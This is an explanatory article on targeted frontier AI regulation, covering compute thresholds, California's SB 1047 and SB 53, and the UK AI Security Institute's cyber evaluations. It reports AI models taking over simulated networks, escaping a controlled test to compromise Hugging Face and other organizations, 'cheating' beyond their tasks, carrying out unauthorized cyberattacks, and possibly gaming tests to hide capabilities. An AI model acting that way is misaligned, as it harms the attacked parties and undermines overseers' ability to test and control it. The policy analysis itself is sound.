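# Targeted regulation of frontier AI and the government capacity to enforce it

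## What targeted regulation is and what enforcing it takes

Targeted regulation of frontier AI places legal duties only on the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Researchers set out the idea in 2023, California passed a law of this kind in 2025, and members of Congress have since drafted federal versions. The rules are meant to prevent severe harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a large cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. They depend on the government being able to tell whether a company has obeyed them, and passing a law does not by itself create that ability.

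A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could possess capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can serve many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues wrote "could" because they wanted duties to apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. They left out narrow systems, such as a model that searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more specific laws should deal with cases where developers intend the harm or can foresee it.

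"Frontier" can mean the cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, or any model above a set level of risk, a category that gradually fills with models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023 for two research centers in Washington, distinguished the two meanings. They thought the moving definition was more workable, since they mainly wanted governments to see what new models could do. Under that definition, though, the rules can stop covering a dangerous capability once it is no longer new.

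Laws usually define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because it can be measured. Duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, which was probably more than any developer had used to train a model at the time.

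### Why single out a few developers

Rules for most products apply at the point of sale or use. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this is too late for frontier models. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more compute, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared abruptly in several language models, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users then discover further abilities after release by connecting the model to tools or finding better prompts. Safeguards help, but determined users had repeatedly bypassed them. Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. A thief can copy one before its release, and after Meta gave selected researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, users posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained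 model) on several websites within a week.

The other two reasons are that the rules would cover few companies and that those companies could afford to comply. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing alone, so the rules would reach only a handful of well-resourced firms. A company that can pay for such a training run can also pay a team to assess the model's risks, which a start-up or university laboratory may not be able to do. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, also describe it as aimed at a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

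The argument from small numbers weakens over time, however, because other developers commonly reproduce a new result within one to two years, as Anderljung and colleagues noted. Targeted rules therefore cover a dangerous capability when it first appears, but less well as cheaper models acquire it, unless lawmakers adjust the threshold.

In 2023 this argument was about future models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the systems then in use did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities. By late 2026 governments had measured such capabilities, at least for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over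 the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's earlier exercise, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, until April. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design and build, and that the models solved it the first time it was used.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. It also lists caveats: the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened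 organization.

Real incidents also support this. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have themselves carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized. These incidents don't establish how close the biological or loss-of-control risks are.

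### Whom, what and how

A targeted regime has to specify whom it covers, what they must do and how the state enforces it. California's SB 53 covers all three in a fairly short statute, whose text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Coverage can depend on whether a model exceeds a compute threshold or on a company's spending or revenue. Lawyers call the second approach entity-based regulation when the rules also address how the company operates. SB 53 combines the two tests. It defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. The legislature stated in the law that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier,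 but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

As for demands, the basic document is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A regime can add:

- testing for dangerous capabilities, before release and sometimes by outsiders
- reports of critical safety incidents, which each law defines in its own way
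- security against theft of the model's weights
- audits, in which an outsider checks whether the company does what its framework promises.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other proposals would require companies to tell the government about a model earlier. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and report large data centers.

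Enforcement can range from voluntary certification, to an authority that can find and punish violations, to a license that a company needs before it can release a model or even train one. Some recent schemes assign part of the checking to licensed private auditors. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so the state has to judge the company's conduct against a document the company wrote. The law doesn't give the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services the power to run their own tests on a model.

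### Two other ways to regulate

Use-based regulation attaches duties to what an AI system does, whoever built it. An employer that screens job applicants with software would have to check for discrimination whether the software runs on a frontier model or a simple statistical formula. Toner and Fist acknowledge that many harms, including algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job loss, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so rules for frontier developers alone would neglect them. Agencies that already supervise banks or hospitals also know those settings well. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that sector rules are valuable but expected them to leave some of the gravest risks uncovered, because nobody can list in advance everyone who will use a general-purpose model. Those users include criminals and hostile governments, which do not operate in a supervised sector.

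Under liability, an injured person sues after the harm and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The prospect of paying gives developers a reason to take care, and the government does not have to write rules in advance or know which precautions work. But a claimant has to trace the harm to a particular model and usually has to show fault, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets. Anderljung and colleagues thought it much easier to hold someone liable for a narrow model built to be dangerous, because that developer's state of mind is clear. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether liability should complement regulation or could replace it in some contexts.

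### What a regulator needs

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Toner and Fist cited agencies' lack of it as one reason to start small. They suggested a registry where developers would report training compute, test results and security practices. They said the office running it could act as a "seed crystal" for greater capacity later.

The capacity to enforce frontier AI regulation consists of expertise, access to information, legal authority, money and independence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies on some of these. A policy that only acknowledges the need for resources scores lower than one that sets aside funding and requires specific technical, legal and ethical expertise.

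A hypothetical case shows how the five depend on one another. A law requires a developer to test each new model for skill at cyberattacks and to hold back any model that proves dangerous. The developer reports that its latest model is harmless, but its testers stopped every attempt after one hour, and the model needs fifteen hours to succeed. A regulator without expertise would not notice that the time limit was a problem. If it had experts but no access to information, they would suspect the limit but could not get the test logs or the model to check. With access but no legal authority, it could prove the fault but could not make the developer act. Without money, it could not pay for the computing time to repeat the test or for lawyers to defend its order in court. Without independence, it could do all this work and still be barred from publishing the results by a minister who had just announced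 the developer's new data center.

A legislature can supply authority and money by a vote, but expertise takes longer to build. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, caused in part by uncompetitive pay.

### Knowing less than the company

Developers know far more about their models than any government does, a gap known as information asymmetry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on over 100 experts. According to CADE's summary of the report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep key information to themselves, and tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves afterwards.

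When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have little information about it, and a regulator may not even know it exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but has no power to demand those facts until it has done so. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

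Disclosure is the standard remedy, but it depends on recipients understanding the information. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) recounts that supervisors lacked the technical skill to judge whether those models did what the banks claimed, and that the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) expects a harder version of this problem with frontier AI. Regulators now rely on expertise that lets them talk credibly with developers but not build a model themselves. That is adequate while the obstacle is company secrecy, but much less so if a model can game its tests and conceal what it can do, because the developer may then not know either.

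### Capture and integrity

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future*, drawing on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's survey of research, describes how this can happen without bribery when firms offer regulators expertise they lack, mixed with the firms' own interests. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes something similar in ordinary rulemaking. An advocacy campaign may send an agency a million form comments, but the agency's lawyers will concentrate on industry's detailed technical submissions, which preview the arguments of a later lawsuit.

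A regulator short of expertise is thus easier to capture, but hiring experts from industry carries some of the same risk. John Nay and Troy Paredes, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, urge agencies to hire computer scientists and AI engineers, including from the private sector. Both men work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and expect agencies with such staff to grow more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raised the possibility of cooling-off periods between a job in industry and one at the regulator.

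Their own white paper had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they wrote that it was healthy for readers to be suspicious of this. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI also gave technical help to the workshops that Toner and Fist ran, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The companies with the most at stake thus contributed expertise to the first proposals, though the arguments may still be sound.

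Institutional integrity is a public body's ability to reach and publish findings based on the evidence, free of improper political or commercial influence. An agency can lose it through capture by the industry it regulates, or through pressure from a government that wants good news about a favored industry or bad news about a company it dislikes. Fixed terms for the agency's head, or a budget that a minister cannot cut at will, make political pressure harder to apply. They offer less protection against an official who softens a finding unprompted, hoping to work for a developer later.

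## 2023–2024: Drawing the line by training compute

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules that would apply both during a model's development and after its release. The plan combined safety standards, ways to keep the government informed, and ways to make companies comply.

Experts from companies, universities and civil society would write the standards, and governments could later turn them into law. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably they work as intended, let outside experts test them, and restrict release according to the risk. A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that helps create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them could go on sale with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If a system could design a pandemic pathogen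 and order its manufacture, the developer should store it securely, not release it, and consider deleting it. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months, because users keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of a model. They admitted that the tests were immature, since testers mostly chose a bad behavior and improvised ways to provoke it, which made the results depend heavily on individual judgment.

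The second building block was giving the regulator information. Developers would register their work and report on it, auditors would examine the developers, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers. Because the regulator would then hold valuable secrets that could be stolen, the white paper advised it to collect only what it needed and restrict access to a few people.

Voluntary certification was the mildest way to get companies to comply, but Anderljung and colleagues doubted that it would be enough. A supervisory authority could demand documents, inspect sites, fine companies and publish the names of offenders, but it would mostly act after a breach. Licensing would let the government act before one. Companies might need a license only to release a model, as with new medicines, or also to develop one, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use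 models internally. The stricter version had precedents in the United States, where builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues still thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and they worried that it would concentrate power in the companies that got licenses.

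Several licensing proposals of the time took the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined why drug approval works. The regulator can identify the molecule and the firm, and it can monitor the trials. Researchers also know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and there are established ways to measure this. Because the FDA can refuse approval, firms run more trials than they otherwise would and follow its instructions on how to run them. Carpenter and Ezell argued that frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define, many parties develop and deploy it, and nobody can list the possible harms and assign them probabilities. They left open the possibility of an approval regime later, once testing methods had improved and governments had learned from other forms of regulation.

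### Why compute became the trigger

Under any of these schemes, a company has to know before it starts training whether the rules apply. Capability tests cannot settle this because the model does not exist yet. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues considered exempting any model expected to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. But a new model can beat an older one with less compute if it has a better algorithm or better data, and a regulator would need sensitive technical details to notice. They also considered a fixed compute threshold, which is simple, objective, and possible for a developer to check in advance. They made no definite recommendation.

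A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers in its plans. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

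where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Such a model is well above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10^26 that American lawmakers preferred. Its developer would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters.

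Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 20,000 chips for about six months. A cloud company can calculate a run's compute from its own usage records without seeing the model's design or training data, so an outsider could in principle check a developer's figure. In practice, governments have relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

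Chips are also physical goods, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make them suitable for governance: detectability, excludability (a government can deny someone access to them), quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and counted only the final large training run, excluding staff. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier estimated roughly $100 million or more for a 10^26 run. But the computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money.

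The link between compute and danger is more contested. Scaling laws describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as developers add compute. Lower error tends to mean greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. But none of these correlations is perfect. Some abilities improve suddenly with scale and a few get worse, and the harm a capability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

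Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and wanted governments to use it only as an initial filter. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. American environmental regulators similarly carry out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

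### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put the 10^26-operation threshold into effect in October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the order's two definitions of the models it covered. The first describes a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could argue at length about whether its model fits that description, so the order also told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until it did, the second definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

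Companies above the line had to tell the government about training runs they were conducting or planning and describe how they protected the model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate reporting duty applied to computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

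The order followed the white paper's advice on information but stopped well short of licensing. Companies had to report test results, but the government could not block a release because of a bad result. The order also rested on presidential authority rather than a new statute, so the next president could revoke it. Donald Trump did so in January 2025 and adopted what *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes as a "light touch" approach. Ansari still considers the order a useful precedent because it showed that a government can run a reporting system based on compute, but nobody had tested how accurately a company would report if it had something to hide.

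### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have written a similar line into law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The version of the bill that the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered models that reached this performance with less compute because of better algorithms. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this test. The final version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also applied to anyone who adapted such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations at a cost of over $10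 million.

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 10^26 run already cost more than $100 million when the legislature voted, so the cost floor made no difference at that point. But if the price of compute halves about every two years, the same run would cost about $50 million in 2026, and the bill would no longer cover it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. The final version therefore risked covering too few models as compute became cheaper, whereas the May version had risked covering too many as algorithms improved.

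The bill demanded much more than Biden's order. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, data centers would also have had to verify the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

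The bill provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety and in weapons of mass destruction, among others. The board's main job would have been to approve the state agency's guidance for developers and auditors and its changes to the thresholds. An earlier version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to supervise developers, but legislators removed the division in August. The final bill therefore relied on auditors and lawsuits for enforcement and gave the state no technical staff of its own to examine models.

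In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

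### Whether compute is good enough

Two months before the veto, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the most detailed case against compute thresholds. Sara Hooker led the research group Cohere For AI and was also a listed author of the 2023 white paper, which warned that not every author endorsed every claim. She pointed out that no model then in use met the criteria in Biden's order, so the threshold rested on a belief that more compute would bring new dangers. Hooker thought that people are worse than they think at predicting which skills will emerge at which scale. She called the thresholds of the day "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

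Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what the thresholds were for, since an error matters less if crossing the line only leads to a report and some tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if a registration rule covers a harmless model, a company does some unnecessary paperwork. Bans or strict conditions on release need better evidence. This defense works well for Biden's order but less well for SB 1047, where the same number would have triggered yearly audits and a duty not to release dangerous models. Even under SB 1047, though, the ban depended on an assessment of the individual model.

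There was also evidence that training compute was a rough guide to capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observed that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is a reason to expect new dangers to appear first in models above a high threshold, though models trained with less compute catch up later.

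It is hard to say which way a compute threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but falling prices and growing budgets bring more models above it every year, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 81 models above 10^26 operations and 165 above 10^25, and warned that such numbers could strain governments' ability to monitor them. An office staffed to examine a handful of models a year could give most of them only a superficial review. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as newer models did better on standard tests. That would account for better algorithms but add to the regulator's workload.

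Companies may also try to stay under the line. Toner and Fist compared this to American banking, where some customers split large sums into smaller ones because banks must report transactions above $10,000. An AI developer could try something similar when it counts compute. One dispute was whether to count only the large initial training run or also the later stages that refine a model. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out the later stages because these usually added only about 1 percent to the total, though they acknowledged that such refinements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Developers have since put far more computation into later training, which weakens the case for leaving it out. A model can also perform better if it gets more computation each time someone uses it, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could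 let models below a training threshold match those above it.

Most of these critics wanted better or additional measures. Toner and Fist discussed adding test scores, development cost or the number of users. Each has drawbacks. The number of users is unknown before release, for example, and a company can deliberately lower its model's score on a particular test more easily than it can do without compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* concludes that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risks well. On this view, the compute threshold partly makes up for the lack of such agencies, and a government with skilled testers could rely on it less.

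### Regulating models or regulating uses

Newsom's complaint about uses is part of a wider dispute over whether the law should regulate the development of models at all. Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, recently argued against doing so. He considers rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine feasible and already under way. He sees development as different because the knowledge is public, the chips are on sale and software leaves no trace that inspectors could detect from outside. A nuclear program needs uranium and enrichment plants, whereas Koonin argues that training a model on a rented cluster looks the same as forecasting the weather. He adds that a company that dislikes its regulator can move abroad or publish its model.

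This argument is stronger against a global treaty than against a domestic law for a few large companies. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters. Trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it would use about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold. Training runs above that threshold need thousands of chips for months, and few companies can supply them. Detection from usage records is also more feasible than he suggests. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though only when users were not trying to disguise it.

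To address the problem of companies moving abroad, Anderljung and colleagues proposed applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, so that a developer who wanted those customers would have to comply wherever it was based. This does little about models that anyone can download or a foreign government's own program, so Koonin's objection still applies to those cases.

Use-based rules also have a gap. When a criminal misuses a general-purpose model, its developer is the only party the law can easily reach. Koonin's own proposals partly reflect this. He opposes requiring government approval before release, but he wants frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents and open them to a designated government body. That body could require fixes before a problem became a crisis. These rules would apply to developers,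 and in some respects they would be stronger than Biden's order.

### Present harms and smaller models

Critics also objected that a focus on the frontier neglects harms that AI already causes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company behind Hooker's research group, warned that compute thresholds could draw safety staff and money away from near-term risks. Heim and Koessler accepted that most legal duties for AI should not depend on compute. They proposed addressing bias in hiring through rules on applications, and copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act combines all of these in one law. Cohere's concern about resources remains even with several sets of rules, because a government with few AI experts still has to decide where to put them.

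Smaller specialized models are a harder problem. Anderljung and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. A threshold of 10^26 operations is meant for general-purpose models and would not cover such small systems. Anderljung and colleagues proposed leaving these to more specific laws. That works for someone who sets out to build a weapon, but it is less convincing for a company that sells a legitimate research tool that a customer then misuses.

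Biden's order had partly covered specialized models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, a thousandth of the general threshold. SB 1047 had no such provision, so Newsom's criticism about specialized models was fair. Legislators could have added a lower threshold for biology, but that would not have met his demand for rules that depend on how people use a system.

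## 2023–2026: Britain hires testers before it legislates

While American legislators argued over compute thresholds, Britain hired people to test frontier AI models and put off writing a law. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to find out what the most capable models could do, preferably before their release. It gave the institute money and staff but no power to require anyone to hand over a model, and the institute still has no such power as of December 2026.

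At an international summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let governments test models before release. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a House of Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

In its report for the year to spring 2026, DSIT, the department for science and technology, said the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, grown to over 100 technical staff and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. These agreements are voluntary. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that only the United States had similar access to models before release, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

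The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing center's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than a year's budget, though the government may spread it over several years.

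Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the Prime Minister. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute's website.

In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI and mentions its "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office.

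In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its task. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. That makes sense for a staff of this size, but it leaves bias to other regulators, many of which have little technical expertise, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

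### A simulated attack in 32 steps

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose dangers people disagreed about. The institute had early access. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, its task was to establish whether the model really was much better at hacking than earlier models.

The testers used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these exercises test particular skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

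For that reason the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with scouting the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The exercise is easier than a real attack in some ways, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A model could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. The testers counted the steps it completed, so they learned something even from attempts that fell short.

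Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes systems that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

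Anthropic then gave the AI Security Institute a later version of the same model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance in nearly one comparison in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, makes a real improvement more likely.

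The test needed little computing power by the field's standards. Ten full-length attempts use a billion tokens, while the model in the earlier calculation of training compute was trained on 15.6 trillion. A government can run a test like this without owning anything close to the hardware that trained the model, though Britain does have a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government mostly needs people who can build a realistic network and work out what the model did there.

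The institute also has to keep building new tests. It measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the institute had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a strict token limit, so the institute could no longer use them to measure how much better the next model was. Harder tests followed, including Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's models later took over.

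### What a government learns by testing for itself

The institute has run the same tests of cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models and with competitors' models under the same conditions. Anthropic could have run a similar exercise and published the result, but a developer usually can't test a rival's unreleased model.

The institute also chose the token limit. It found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so officials knew the model could probably do better than 3 in 10. A company that wanted a reassuring number could have set a lower limit. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on their defenses.

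The institute still depended on Anthropic for the version it tested. Within weeks of the April test, a stronger version of the same model had outperformed the first estimate. Without legal powers, a tester can't insist on seeing a company's most capable version.

Government testers also need secure facilities, because they instruct models to break into computers, and a mistake in the setup can expose real computers to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. According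 to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

The institute's research on "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks its rules, suggests that such behaviour may become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. Test networks therefore need reliable isolation and people to monitor the model. A mistake like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy could give a model a route to the internet if it happened at the edge of a network. These precautions add to the cost of testing and make it harder to hand the work to small outside groups.

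### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make the general case for building capacity first and regulating later. They start from five assumptions:

- AI that transforms society may arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules.
- Nobody yet knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
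- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Capable institutions take a long time to build.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should prepare to regulate now and avoid heavy restrictions until the need is clear. Preparing would let the government act competently if AI develops fast, though taxpayers will have paid for some unneeded expertise if it develops slowly or safely. They think leaving safety to the market is too risky because competition pushes companies to underinvest in it. Strict early rules could drive developers abroad, and Winter and Bullock doubt anyone knows yet what those rules should require.

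Much of this depends on the fifth assumption, because a government that could assemble a skilled staff in a few months could wait. Britain's institute needed more than two years to reach 100 technical staff, which suggests that a government can't hire that quickly.

Technical staff can also be useful when there is no law to enforce. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the Government Cyber Unit had used frontier AI in two pilot programs to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

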